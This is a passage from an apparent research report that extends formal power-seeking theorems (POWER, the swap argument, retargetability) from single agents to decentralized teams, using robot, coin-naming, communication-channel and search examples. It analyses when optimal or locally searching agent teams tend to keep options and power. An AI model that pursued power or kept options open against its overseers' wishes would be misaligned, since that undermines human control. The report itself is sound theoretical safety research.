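A single agent that can't see the doors has a similar problem, and replacing the state with the agent's belief solves it. For a team, specifying what every member has observed is not enough. Suppose both cameras indicate left. Someone who saw both would assign a probability of 0.94 to the left door, so pushing left would be worth 9.4 and pushing right 0.6. Yet "always push right" is optimal for the team. Robot 1 doesn't know when the cameras agree, so it can't follow a special rule for that case.

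We can avoid the ambiguity by evaluating the whole occupancy state at once. Peralez and colleagues define its optimal value as the highest expected total that any joint policy can achieve over the remaining steps. Using this value in the definition of POWER from Turner and colleagues gives

POWER(σ, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[max over π of Σ σ(s, H)(V(π, s, H) − R(s))].

The sum runs over states and joint histories, and V(π, s, H) is the value of continuing with the joint policy π from state s after history H. Each agent's part of π can depend only on that agent's share of H and on what it observes later. The maximum is outside the sum, as in the definition for beliefs.

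This number measures what the team can do from a given state of the world and a given distribution of information. Two teams in the same physical situation can therefore have different POWER, for example because one has used its cameras and the other has not. The past joint policy affects POWER only through σ.

For each joint policy, the expected value is linear in σ, so the best value is a maximum of linear functions and hence convex. Peralez and colleagues use this convexity to speed up planning. It also implies that if a public announcement tells every agent which of two occupancy states the team is in, the average POWER afterwards is at least as high as the POWER of the mixture beforehand. A private message to one agent can't lower the team's POWER either, provided the planner can take it into account when choosing the joint policy, because the agent can ignore it.

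### Mixing joint policies

So far each agent's policy has been deterministic. If the agents randomize, the team can also reach lotteries over outcomes, and which lotteries it can reach depends on whether the agents share a source of randomness.

Suppose we want the robots to push left together half the time and right together the other half. If each tosses its own coin, they push left together a quarter of the time, push right together a quarter of the time, and jam the table in the remaining half. Biased coins don't solve the problem. If robot 1 pushes left with probability p₁ and robot 2 with probability p₂, the probability of a jam is

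p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂,

which is zero only if p₁ and p₂ are both 0 or both 1. The robots can avoid a jam only by always pushing the same way. Following their cameras makes their pushes agree more often, but still only 68% of the time.

The gap arises because the probability of any course of events is a product, with one factor for the environment and one for each agent. If only one robot randomizes between two policies, the team's lottery moves along a straight line between two deterministic lotteries. If both randomize independently, it generally moves along a curve instead, which misses many of the mixtures. For instance, when both push left with the same probability p, the probabilities of "both left", "both right" and "jam" are p², (1 − p)² and 2p(1 − p).

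Shared randomness lets the robots coordinate their random choices. Before they separate, someone can give both of them the same list of random bits, and they push left together on a 0 and right together on a 1. This requires no communication during execution. Zhang and colleagues use a common random number generator as a "correlation device" so that agents planning separately arrive at the same plan. With enough shared random bits, a team can approximate any weighted average of its deterministic lotteries to any desired accuracy.

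Neither kind of randomness raises the best expected reward. A random joint policy's expected reward is a weighted average of the expected rewards of deterministic joint policies, so it can't exceed the highest of them. Oliehoek and colleagues describe two agents who want to meet at either of two places and don't mind which. Choosing the place with a shared coin works as well as always meeting at the first. If a team maximizes expected reward, we can therefore ignore the mixtures and use the finite list of deterministic lotteries. But the mixtures matter if a team picks at random among all acceptable lotteries, because adding them changes the set it picks from.

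### Naming a hidden coin

The following example is not from any of these papers. It compares two teams whose members observe the same things, but only one team's members can share what they see.

Agent 1 first chooses between "close" and "open". Closing gives outcome z. If agent 1 opens, it must name the side shown by a hidden fair coin, and the outcome is x if it is right and y if it is wrong. Before naming a side, agent 1 gets a reading from a sensor that is correct 3/4 of the time. Agent 2 sees the coin, but nothing it does affects what agent 1 observes.

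Let q be the highest probability with which the team can get whichever of x and y it prefers. If the agents can pool their information, q = 1. Otherwise agent 1 has only its sensor, and q = 3/4. To get y, it names the side that the sensor does not indicate. If agent 1 had no sensor either, q would be 1/2. After opening, the best expected reward is q times the larger of the rewards for x and y, plus (1 − q) times the smaller.

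Suppose the utilities are 10, 9 and 0 in some order. If z has the 10, closing is best. If z has the 0, opening is best. Information matters only when z has the 9. Opening then gives 10 with pooled information but only 7.5 with local information, so the team that can't pool its information closes. If the middle utility is 5 instead, 7.5 is enough, and both teams open. Each set of utilities has six arrangements:

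| Information available to agent 1 | q | Opening is better with utilities 10, 9, 0 | Opening is better with utilities 10, 5, 0 | Probability that opening is optimal with uniform rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 1 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 2/3 |
| Local | 3/4 | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 7/12 |
| None | 1/2 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6, plus 2 ties | 1/2 |

The last column assumes that the three rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The better of two such rewards averages 2/3 and the worse averages 1/3, so opening is worth 2q/3 + (1 − q)/3 = (1 + q)/3 on average. Because z's reward is uniform, the chance that it falls below any given value between 0 and 1 equals that value, so the probability that opening is optimal is also (1 + q)/3. For a far-sighted team, the occupancy state after opening has a POWER of (1 + q)/3, and the one after closing has a POWER of 1/2.

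With local information, opening is thus optimal more often than not under uniform rewards, even though closing is optimal for two-thirds of the arrangements of 10, 9 and 0. Within an orbit, the result depends on how far the middle utility lies from the lowest towards the highest, as a fraction of the distance between them. For 10, 9 and 0 this fraction is nine-tenths. Opening is optimal for four of the six arrangements if the fraction is below q, and for two if it is above. With uniform rewards, the fraction is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so opening is optimal for four arrangements three-quarters of the time and for two otherwise, which averages to 7/12. A claim about "most" reward functions in the sense of Turner and colleagues has to hold in every orbit, so the claim that opening is optimal for most reward functions still fails despite this average.

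The copy condition fails here for the same reason as in the workshop with hidden wiring. With pooled information, the team can get x for certain or y for certain after opening, and these are two copies of closing. With local information, the chances of x and y after opening are 3/4 and 1/4, 1/4 and 3/4, or 1/2 each, so the team can't make either outcome certain.

We would get the same numbers for a single robot with a wiring diagram that is correct 3/4 of the time. Unlike that robot, the team already has the missing information, because agent 2 knows the coin. The two agents' observations together therefore always reveal the full state, a property Oliehoek and colleagues call joint observability. So joint observability is not enough for the MDP theorem to carry over to teams.

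Lauri and Oliehoek study a related loss for teams whose task is to estimate something hidden. They start from a reward for the accuracy of a joint estimate computed from all the agents' observations after the task ends. This reward is generally not a dot product of fixed rewards and state probabilities, so the swap argument doesn't apply to it directly. They replace it with an ordinary reward by having each agent make its own prediction at the end and averaging the agents' scores. If both agents in the coin example did this, with a score of 1 for a correct prediction, agent 2 would average 1 and agent 1 would average 3/4. The team would average 7/8, while someone who saw both agents' observations would score 1. They prove that the loss from predicting separately is bounded, and give a condition under which it is zero.

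Zhang and colleagues point out that agents can share information by changing their surroundings in ways that others observe, so agents that can't speak may still be able to signal. Suppose agent 2 can switch a lamp on for heads and leave it off for tails, and agent 1 reads the lamp correctly 95% of the time. Agent 1 should then trust the lamp over its own sensor, and q rises to 0.95. With utilities of 10, 9 and 0, opening is again better in four of the six arrangements, because opening is worth 9.5 when closing is worth 9. With utilities of 10, 9.8 and 0, opening is still better in only two.

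## A theorem on keeping options open for joint policies

Nobody appears to have published a power-seeking theorem for Dec-POMDPs, although an informal version may exist on a forum or blog. Thorstad surveys power-seeking theorems but concentrates on MDPs, and *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* deals with a single agent's options. The theorem below directly applies known results about sets of lotteries. Most of the work is checking that joint policies based on local histories produce sets to which those results apply.

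### The statement

Consider a Dec-POMDP with a finite horizon and a finite list of outcomes, and let a and b be two joint actions available to the team at the first step. Let A be the set of lotteries over outcomes produced by all deterministic joint policies that begin with a, and define B likewise for b. The lotteries available after any other first joint action form a third set, R. A reward function strictly favours B if B contains an optimal lottery and A does not, and strictly favours A if the reverse holds.

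Suppose an involution φ of the outcomes maps A into B and R onto itself. Then in every orbit, at least as many reward functions strictly favour B as strictly favour A.

The proof uses the swap argument. If r strictly favours A, then φr strictly favours B. Because φ maps R onto itself, the best score among the remaining lotteries is the same under r and φr, so none of them can change this result.

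The condition on R is unnecessary if we ask only which of a and b is better, not whether either is optimal. Lemma B.9 of Turner and Tadepalli covers such two-way comparisons. It applies to any score for a set of lotteries, such as the best expected reward, that never falls when the set gains an option and stays the same if we relabel the outcomes in both the lotteries and the reward function.

### Checking the proof against local histories

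The MDP proof starts from a list of tables that map states to actions. For a team, each entry on the list is a joint policy, which gives each agent a table from local histories to actions. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes the variable hidden from an individual agent as the state of the world together with every other agent's history. This makes it hard for the agent to find a good action, but the proof uses only the lottery that each joint policy produces, which the planner can in principle calculate. The argument also holds if the agents' sensors share sources of error, because this changes only the probabilities in the lotteries.

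The list of lotteries must also stay the same when we permute the rewards. This condition would fail if the agents could see their rewards, because a different reward function would give them different observations. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) uses a model in which the complete record of an episode includes the rewards, but an agent's local history contains only its own actions and observations. Permuting the rewards therefore leaves every joint policy's lottery unchanged. The theorem does not hold as stated for a team that can see its rewards during the task.

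The next step divides the list by first joint action. This works because every local history is empty at the start, so a deterministic joint policy produces the same first joint action in every run. The rest of the proof uses only the sets A, B and R. It doesn't use the value of any individual state or require an agent to act the same way whenever a situation recurs.

The theorem still assumes a single decision-maker, but this is now the planner, not an agent, because someone has to compare the joint policies and choose the best one.

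### Choices after the first step

Once the agents have made private observations, the team can no longer choose a joint action directly. If the two robots at the table both follow their cameras, they both push left with probability 0.34, both push right with probability 0.34, and otherwise push in different directions. A single plan can therefore produce any of the four joint actions.

The planner also can't set the joint action separately for each pair of camera readings, because neither robot sees the other's camera. In a 2012 paper on teams whose members move independently, Dibangoye and colleagues likewise note that the planner has to select joint actions together, through decentralized decision rules, rather than separately.

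At a later step, the theorem therefore compares two joint decision rules, d and d′, from a given occupancy state. The set A contains the lotteries available if the team uses d now and any rules afterwards, and the set B contains those available if it uses d′ now instead. The same applies at the first step if the agents receive observations before they move.

The robots have 16 joint decision rules just before they push. "Both follow their cameras" gives the lottery (0.64, 0.04, 0.32) over *through the door*, *hits the shut door* and *jams*, and "both do the opposite" gives (0.04, 0.64, 0.32). Swapping the first two outcomes exchanges these lotteries. It also exchanges (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) with (0.1, 0.4, 0.5) and leaves the team's other three lotteries unchanged. The same argument applies with the two rules exchanged, so in every orbit exactly as many reward functions strictly favour following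 the cameras as strictly favour doing the opposite.

If the robots always push the same way, they get the lottery (0.5, 0.5, 0). No permutation turns either of the other two lotteries into this one, so the theorem does not rank this rule against the other two. Such gaps also arise for single agents. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* proves that no convergent instrumental goal, including power, gives a complete ranking of the options an agent might face.

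### Several copies

If B contains n copies of A, Lemma B.9 implies that in every orbit, at least n times as many reward functions make b better than a as make a better than b.

For claims about what the team will choose from all its options, Turner and Tadepalli also require each involution to map C, the set of all the team's lotteries, onto itself. The result then covers every decision rule that depends only on expected utilities.

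The conditions are weaker for a team that maximizes expected reward. Each involution must still leave the other copies unchanged and map R onto itself, but B may contain any number of extra lotteries, because these cannot lower its best score. In either case, B does at least as well as A for at least n/(n + 1) of each orbit.

### Infinitely many joint policies

A reward function over m outcomes has an orbit of at most m! members, however many joint policies there are. The two-way comparison therefore needs finitely many outcomes but not finitely many policies. If A and B are infinite, we can replace the best score in each set with the supremum of its scores, the smallest number that none of them exceeds, and the inequalities in the swap argument still hold. If B has the higher supremum, some joint policy that begins with b beats every joint policy that begins with a, even if no joint policy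 is optimal.

If the list of outcomes is infinite, the orbit can be infinite too, and so can the number of reward functions on each side. In that case, "at least as many" no longer describes a majority.

For example, suppose the robots can either stay at home or go to the table, where they can look at their cameras as many times as they like before pushing. Each look is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. If each robot takes 25 looks and follows the majority, the table goes through the door with probability above 0.999. More looks bring this probability closer to 1 but never make it exactly 1, so the robots have no exact copy of a guaranteed outcome there, although the supremum is the same as if they did.

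Similarly, the robots can make the probability of hitting the shut door as close to 1 as they like, and they can guarantee a jam. Going to the table therefore offers three copies of staying at home, two of them only in the limit. If the four outcomes have different rewards, there are 24 ways to assign those rewards to the outcomes, and going to the table is better in 18 of them. The count is finite even though the robots have infinitely many joint policies, because it is over reward functions.

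### Relabelled copies of a team's problem

For most teams, it isn't feasible to list the lotteries in A and B to look for copies, but we can check a structural condition instead. Suppose that after a, the team faces some problem D, and that after b, it can choose among n relabelled copies of D in which each agent has the same information as in D. Then B contains n copies of A.

We adapt a precise definition of "relabelled" from research on zero-shot coordination, which studies agents that train separately and have to cooperate the first time they meet. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu et al., 2020) introduced equivalence mappings, which rename a Dec-POMDP's states, actions and observations without changing the problem. Treutlein and colleagues generalized these to isomorphisms between two Dec-POMDPs. An isomorphism pairs off the agents, the states, each agent's actions and each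 agent's observations so that the rewards and the starting, transition and observation probabilities all match. Our condition drops the requirement on rewards, because we permute them. Instead, any two histories that lead to the same outcome in D must lead to the same outcome in the copy.

An isomorphism also translates policies. An agent in the copy translates its local history into the labels of D, finds the action its counterpart would take, and translates that action back into the copy's labels. Each agent uses only its own history, so a team without communication can carry out the translated joint policy.

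Theorem 22 of Treutlein and colleagues states that a history has the same probability under the original joint policy as the translated history has under the translated policy. They prove it by induction over time steps. Each step multiplies the probability of the history so far by a transition probability, an observation probability and one action probability for each agent. Every factor equals its translated counterpart, so the products are equal. The induction also works without rewards. Adding up the probabilities of the histories that lead to each outcome shows that the two lotteries differ only in the names of their outcomes.

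If D and its copies share no outcomes, the i-th involution swaps the outcomes of D with those of the i-th copy and leaves all others in place. D and its copies may share an outcome, such as "nothing happens", if every involution leaves it in place.

The information has to match for each agent. Treutlein and colleagues allow agents to swap places, so a copy in which robots 1 and 2 swap both their cameras and their tasks still counts. If they swap only their cameras, the team sees as much as before, but the better view may belong to a robot that can't use it.

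*High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) extends the definition to problems in which the available actions differ from state to state, as they often will between two branches. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) notes that other-play, the training method of Hu and colleagues, works only if the symmetries are known in advance. The theorem, by contrast, doesn't require the team's members to know that the branches resemble each other.

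Someone applying the theorem has to find the match. Treutlein and colleagues note that finding a Dec-POMDP's symmetries is as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are identical except for their node names. This can be difficult, but it is far easier than finding an optimal joint policy. We may therefore be able to show that one branch contains copies of another even if we can't solve either.

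Symmetries play opposite roles in the two theories. In an example from Hu and colleagues, two agents each pull one of ten levers and get a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents that train separately should pull the tenth, because they can't tell which of the other nine their partner would choose. A planner who writes both policies can choose the same lever for both agents, so all ten levers are options for the team, and the theorem counts them all.

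### One coin or a choice of two

The coin-naming problem from the previous section gives a simple case with two copies. Agent 1 first turns left or right. Turning left leads to room 1, where it must name the side shown by a hidden fair coin. If it turns right, it publicly picks room 2 or room 3, each with its own hidden coin. In every room, agent 1 has a sensor that is correct 3/4 of the time, while agent 2 sees the coin but can't communicate. The six outcomes are naming the coin correctly or incorrectly in each of the three rooms.

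In each room, the team can name the coin correctly with probability 3/4, 1/2 or 1/4. That gives three lotteries on the left and six on the right. Swapping the outcomes of room 1 with those of room 2 maps the set of nine lotteries onto itself and leaves room 3's lotteries unchanged. Likewise, swapping the outcomes of room 1 with those of room 3 maps the set onto itself and leaves room 2's lotteries unchanged. The right therefore contains two copies of the left, so turning right is at least as good as turning left for at least two-thirds of every orbit.

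For example, let the six rewards be 10, 7, 5, 3, 1 and 0. The room with the 10 is worth at least 0.75 × 10 = 7.5, and no other room can be worth more than 0.75 × 7 + 0.25 × 5 = 6.5. So the best room is always the one with the 10, which is on the right in 480 of the 720 arrangements.

The next table varies the agents' information. Three of the outcomes are now worth 1 and three are worth 0, which gives 20 arrangements.

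| What agent 1 learns about the coin | Left better | Right better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor in every room | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Nothing in any room | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Agent 2 tells it the coin in every room | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| Sensor in rooms 2 and 3 only | 4 | 16 | 0 |
| Sensor in room 1 only | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Sensor in every room, and agent 2 can tell it the coin in room 1 only | 12 | 4 | 4 |

In the first three rows, agent 1 has the same information in every room, and at least twice as many arrangements favour the right as favour the left. This holds whether the information is good or bad. In the fourth row, the limit applies only to the smaller branch, and the tendency to turn right gets stronger.

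The result reverses in the last two rows, where most arrangements favour the left. Turning right still leads to two rooms instead of one, but agent 1 knows less there. The final row could describe a team whose radio works near its base but loses contact further away. The team has more places to go if it leaves, but it can't coordinate as well in any of them.

The condition on C can be too strict, as a small change to the rules shows. Suppose agent 2 picks between rooms 2 and 3 after seeing both coins. It can go to room 2 if the coin there shows heads, and to room 3 otherwise. The choice of room then tells agent 1 the answer in room 2, while in room 3 agent 1 relies on its sensor. The team names the coin correctly with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 3/4 = 7/8. This plan has no counterpart that involves room 1, so the involutions no longer map C onto itself. The guarantee of two-thirds still holds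 for a team that maximizes expected reward, because the new plan belongs to the larger branch.

### When the larger branch has better information

Suppose agent 1's sensor is correct 90% of the time in rooms 2 and 3, and still 75% of the time in room 1. Then no deterministic policy that turns right produces a lottery matching the (3/4, 1/4) available on the left. The better sensors still don't make turning right less attractive, because agent 1 could imitate the worse sensor by reversing 3/16 of its readings at random, since 0.9 × 13/16 + 0.1 × 3/16 = 0.75. The resulting lottery is an average of lotteries it can already produce, so including it does not raise the best score on the right. The swap argument therefore works with the imitation as the copy, and the ratio is still at least 2 to 1.

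This kind of imitation comes from a theorem David Blackwell published in 1953. For a single decision-maker in a finite problem, one source of information is at least as good as another for every reward function exactly when adding noise to the first can reproduce the second. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2022) extend the result to teams of any size in *Zero-Sum Games involving Teams against Teams*, and credit Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya with the finite two-player case. The team version allows the noise added to different agents' observations to be correlated. For a team that maximizes expected reward, the structural condition can therefore be loosened to require only that the agents' information in each copy be at least as good, in Blackwell's sense, as their information in the original.

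Blackwell's ordering is only partial, as Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel point out, and many sources of information are incomparable. If one branch has better cameras and the other has a better radio, it may be that neither team's information is a noisy version of the other's. In that case, this way of finding a copy fails, even if the branches are otherwise identical.

### Keeping a communication channel open

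A stronger result holds when the choice is between keeping and cutting a communication channel. Agents in a Dec-POMDP cannot explicitly share information, as *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) notes, so the channel is an addition to the basic model. Assume that messages carry no penalty, take no time, reach nobody outside the team and do not appear in the list of outcomes.

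As with the radio in the table-moving example, the team can still use every joint policy it had without the channel, because the agents can ignore whatever arrives. Keeping the channel therefore can't lower the best expected reward under any reward function over the same outcomes. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (2020) gives the same reason why extra information can't hurt a single decision-maker.

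In a single coin-naming room, let M be the larger of the two rewards and m the smaller. The best expected reward is 0.75M + 0.25m without the channel and M with it. The channel therefore adds a quarter of the difference, so keeping it is strictly better under every reward function that gives different rewards for right and wrong answers. If the team can also decline to name the coin, the channel sometimes adds nothing. When the three outcomes have rewards of 10, 9 and 0 in some order, the channel adds 1 if declining gives 9, 0.25 if declining gives 0, and nothing if declining gives 10.

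*Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2004) shows that when agents can communicate directly, exchanging their local observations is enough for optimal control of the team. The paper also lists possible drawbacks of communication: it uses bandwidth, it can reveal information to competitors, and the agents have to compute their messages. A penalty per message does not change the result, because the team can keep the channel and stay silent, but a fixed penalty for maintaining the channel can change it. If that penalty is 1 and the two rewards in the coin-naming room are 10 and 7, the channel adds only 0.75, so the team does better to remove it.

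The guarantee also depends on the agents sharing one reward function and one planner. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel warn that in games more generally, giving a player more information does not necessarily improve that player's results.

If the outcomes record whether the channel is open, some reward functions will reward cutting it for its own sake. As with the seal on the wiring diagram, the majority result still applies, because the team can keep the channel and ignore it. The coin-naming room now has four outcomes: a right or wrong answer, with the channel open or cut. With rewards of 10, 9, 4 and 0, keeping the channel is better in 20 of the 24 arrangements. With rewards of 10, 6, 4 and 0, the arrangements split 12 to 12, the lowest count for keeping the channel that the theorem allows.

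## When the joint policy is not chosen by a single optimizer

The theorem for joint policies assumes a planner that compares every joint policy and picks the best. That comparison is infeasible for most real teams, so designers use methods that improve a joint policy a little at a time. These methods can stop at a suboptimal joint policy, which changes how many reward functions lead the team to keep its options open.

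### How hard the comparison is

*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* proves that deciding whether a Dec-POMDP has a joint policy with an expected total reward of at least K is NEXP-complete for two or more agents when the horizon is shorter than the number of states. This means it is among the hardest problems in NEXP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" answer can be checked in exponential time, given a proof that may itself be exponentially long.

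| Model, finite horizon | Complexity | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| MDP | P-complete | A polynomial-time algorithm exists |
| POMDP | PSPACE-complete | Probably no polynomial-time algorithm, and known exact ones take exponential time in the worst case |
| Dec-POMDP, two or more agents | NEXP-complete | Certainly no polynomial-time algorithm, and the worst case probably takes doubly exponential time |

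The last row uses "certainly" because P and NEXP have been proven to be different. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, the complexity rises from PSPACE to NEXP because the agents have no common belief state, and a channel that makes all observations public removes this increase.

The hardness proof turns a tiling puzzle into a team problem. The puzzle is to decide whether tiles of a few given types can cover an n-by-n board so that a particular type fills the first corner and all neighbouring tiles are compatible. In the team problem, the environment picks two squares at random and reveals one to each agent bit by bit, and each agent then names a tile type. The agents must name the same type if their squares are the same, and compatible types if their squares are neighbours. The reward is 0 if they do and −1 otherwise. Neither agent knows the other's square, so the team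 can be sure of getting 0 only if both agents follow the same valid tiling of the whole board.

On a board with 1,024 squares to a side, revealing the two squares takes only 40 steps, but each agent's policy has to specify a tile for over a million squares. An agent that saw both squares would have a much easier task, because it could pick compatible tiles for each pair of squares without having a complete tiling.

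The problem remains NEXP-hard under joint observability, where the agents' combined observations reveal the state. For three agents, this can be shown by taking a hard two-agent problem and adding a third agent that sees the full state but has only one action. The combined observations then reveal the state, but the original two agents are no better off. The conference paper left the two-agent case open, and the journal version of *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* uses a longer construction to prove that it is also NEXP-hard.

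With an infinite horizon, no algorithm can answer the question in every case, even for one agent. *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999) proves this for POMDPs by adapting an earlier result about probabilistic automata. The proof covers discounted, undiscounted and average rewards. The result also holds for teams, because a POMDP is a Dec-POMDP with one agent.

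With discounting, a planner can still approximate an optimal joint policy by cutting off the horizon or by using finite-state controllers, as in *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*. These controllers summarize an agent's history in a fixed number of memory nodes, and an exactly optimal joint policy may need infinitely many nodes. However, Goldman and Zilberstein cite a 2003 result by Rabinovich and colleagues that approximating the optimal joint policy in general remains in the NEXP class of difficulty.

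The theorem still holds, but it describes a real team only if the team's designers can find a joint policy that is optimal or good enough to give the same comparison.

### Easier cases and shortlists

These are worst-case results, and some teams have much easier problems. Goldman and Zilberstein identify classes of Dec-POMDP whose complexity ranges from NEXP to P. In the easiest class, each agent affects and observes only its own part of the world, and the team's reward is a sum of separate rewards. The problem then splits into one MDP per agent, and optimizing each agent's policy separately gives the joint optimum.

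Planners have also done well on harder problems by comparing fewer joint policies. *Improved Memory-Bounded Dynamic Programming for Decentralized POMDPs* (Seuken and Zilberstein, 2012) describes an algorithm that handles the two-agent tiger problem over 100,000 steps, when competing algorithms could not plan beyond 10 steps on the standard problems. It builds plans backwards from the last step and keeps only a few per agent at each stage. Even so, with two actions, five observations and five plans kept per agent, it has to evaluate (2 × 5⁵)² = 39,062,500 pairs of plans in a single stage.

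The improved version considers only the most likely observations when it builds these pairs. With two observations instead of five, there would be (2 × 5²)² = 2,500 pairs. The algorithm then fills in the missing branches by hill climbing, making small changes as long as they help. It compares only a shortlist of plans for the whole team. If no plan on the shortlist keeps options open, the team can fail to do so even when the reward function favours it.

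### When no agent can improve alone

Many methods improve one agent's policy at a time instead of comparing joint policies. When the other agents' policies are fixed, the remaining agent has an ordinary POMDP to solve. The process stops at a joint policy that is person-by-person optimal, meaning that no agent can raise the team's expected reward by changing only its own policy. In game theory, this is a Nash equilibrium among agents with identical rewards.

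Mahajan and Mannan (2013), in *Decentralized stochastic control*, trace the person-by-person approach to Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner's work on organizations. A joint policy is person-by-person optimal if no agent can improve it by changing only its own policy. Every optimal joint policy meets this condition, as *Centralized Versus Decentralized Team Games of Distributed Stochastic Differential Decision Systems* (2013) notes. But a policy that meets it may not be optimal, and Mahajan and Mannan warn that it can be arbitrarily worse than the best one.

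The two robots moving a table show how this happens. Suppose getting through the door is worth 10, hitting the shut door 0, and jamming −10. Four of their 16 joint policies are person-by-person optimal:

| Joint policy | Expected reward | Best a robot can get by changing alone |
|---|---|---|
| Both always push left | 5.0 | −1.0 |
| Both always push right | 5.0 | −1.0 |
| Both follow their cameras | 3.2 | −1.0 |
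| Both do the opposite of their cameras | −2.8 | −4.0 |

In the last row, both robots usually push towards the shut door. If one robot started following its camera, it would usually push towards the open door, but it would also push against its partner more often. If the robots start from a random joint policy and take turns improving their own policies, they end up with 5.0 half the time, 3.2 a quarter of the time and −2.8 a quarter of the time.

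Some teams can't get stuck in this way. *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018) summarizes results going back to Radner for static teams, in which no agent's action affects what another observes. If the cost is a convex function of the actions, then under minor regularity conditions a person-by-person optimal joint policy can be globally optimal. Convexity means that the cost of a compromise between two choices is no higher than the average of their costs. The robots have no such compromise. Pushing left together and pushing right together are each worth 5, but if each robot tosses its own coin to choose between them, the expected reward is −2.5.

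Mahajan and Mannan explain why no simple procedure avoids the problem in general. Planning step by step from shared information requires choosing all the agents' prescriptions together, as the coordinator does in Nayyar and colleagues' approach. If two agents each have three actions and ten possible private readings, each has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible prescriptions, so there are about 3.5 billion possible pairs at a single step.

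### Stay, x or y

In a game invented for this report, two agents each choose *stay*, *x* or *y*. The outcome is x if both choose x, y if both choose y, and a default, d, otherwise. The three outcomes have different utilities, which can be assigned to them in six ways.

A planner that compares all nine joint actions can bring about any of the three outcomes. It leaves d whenever x or y has the highest utility, which happens in four of the six arrangements.

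Now suppose both agents start by staying and then take turns, each changing its action only if the change strictly raises the utility. If one agent switches to x while the other stays, the outcome is still d. No single change affects the outcome, so the team remains at d in all six arrangements, even if x has a utility of one million and d has a utility of zero.

If both agents start at x instead, any single change leads to d. The team keeps x in the three arrangements where x is worth more than d. In the other three, one agent leaves x by choosing stay or y, which are equally good at that moment. If it chooses stay, the team can't leave d. If it chooses y, the other agent can follow, and the team reaches y whenever y is worth more than d.

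| How the team chooses | Arrangements that end at x or y | Arrangements that end at the best outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Compare all joint actions | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Take turns, from both staying | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Take turns, from both at x, ties go to stay | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Take turns, from both at x, ties go to y | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Take turns, from a random joint action, ties go to stay | 2.9 of 6 on average | 4 of 6 on average |

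Every row has the same outcomes, available actions and shared goal. The number of arrangements that leave the default ranges from none to four, depending on where the agents start and how they break ties.

### Testing a search for retargetability

Theorem A.13 covers rules that depend only on the expected utilities of the options. Taking turns also depends on which joint policies are one change apart. For example, suppose d is worth 0, x is worth 10 and y is worth 5, and a team that starts with both agents staying ends at d. If only utilities mattered, swapping the values of d and x would make the team end at x, which would now be worth 0. Instead, the team still ends at d, which is now worth 10.

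Seven of the nine joint actions lead to d and only one leads to x, so relabelling the joint actions cannot swap these outcomes. The duplicates make no difference to a planner that maximizes utility, but a search that moves one step at a time can get stuck if every joint action one step away leads to the same outcome.

The swap argument works for a search if three extra conditions hold. The relabelling must keep joint policies one change apart if they were one change apart before. The search must be as likely to start from any joint policy as from its relabelled counterpart, and it must break ties and order turns without regard to labels. Relabelling the whole problem then relabels the result in the same way.

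This becomes possible if the game is changed slightly, so that d occurs only when both agents stay and every mismatch gives a fourth outcome, m. Swapping the labels "stay" and "x" for both agents then swaps d and x, and swapping "stay" and "y" swaps d and y. If the search starts from a random joint action, at least twice as many arrangements of the four utilities favour ending at x or y as favour ending at d.

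If the search always starts with both agents staying, relabelling changes the starting point and the argument fails. The first agent to move can only produce m, so the team leaves d only when m is worth more than d, which is true in 12 of the 24 arrangements. A planner leaves d in 18.

When no relabelling is available, we can check the definition of retargetability directly. As Turner and Tadepalli do with training algorithms, we treat the entire search, including its starting point and tie-breaking rule, as the decision-maker. In the original game with three outcomes:

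- From both staying, the search is not retargetable from d to the other two outcomes, because changing the utilities has no effect.
- From both at x, with ties going to stay, swapping the utilities of d and x turns each arrangement that ends at d into one that ends at x. The guaranteed ratio is 1 to 1.
- From both at x, with ties going to y, a second swap, of d and y, also works, and the ratio is 2 to 1.
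- From a random joint action, the ratio is also 2 to 1, although the team leaves d only 48% of the time on average.

The last result is possible because the definition depends only on which set is more likely. When d has the middle utility, a random start leads away from d with probability 5/9, which is enough for the arrangement to count.

For a larger team, the tendency could be estimated by shuffling the utilities at random, rerunning the search for each shuffle and recording where the team ends up. With 100 independent runs, the estimated share of runs with a given outcome would have a margin of error of at most about 10 percentage points. The estimate would apply only to one orbit.

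Turner and Tadepalli also conjecture that, under mild conditions, a procedure that converges to a decision rule with the n-to-1 tendency will show the same tendency after enough steps. This would cover a planner that approaches the joint optimum as it gets more computing time, but not a search that stops at the first person-by-person optimum it reaches.

### Getting a new goal to every agent

Changing a team's goal affects only the agents whose policies respond to the change. Suppose a designer changes the utilities in the original game but retrains only agent 1. If agent 2 keeps choosing x, the team can get x or d but never y, and it leaves d in three of the six arrangements. If agent 2 keeps staying, the team gets d whatever agent 1 learns. Similarly, a team can't reach an outcome that needs new behaviour from five agents if only four of them receive the new goal.

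Even an agent that receives the new goal may never come across the behaviour it rewards, as with DQN in Montezuma's Revenge. Turner and Tadepalli also describe an intermediate case in which an algorithm can explore three rooms beyond the first and find a sword there. If it stays in the first room because the key there gives more reward than the sword, swapping the two rewards makes it leave.

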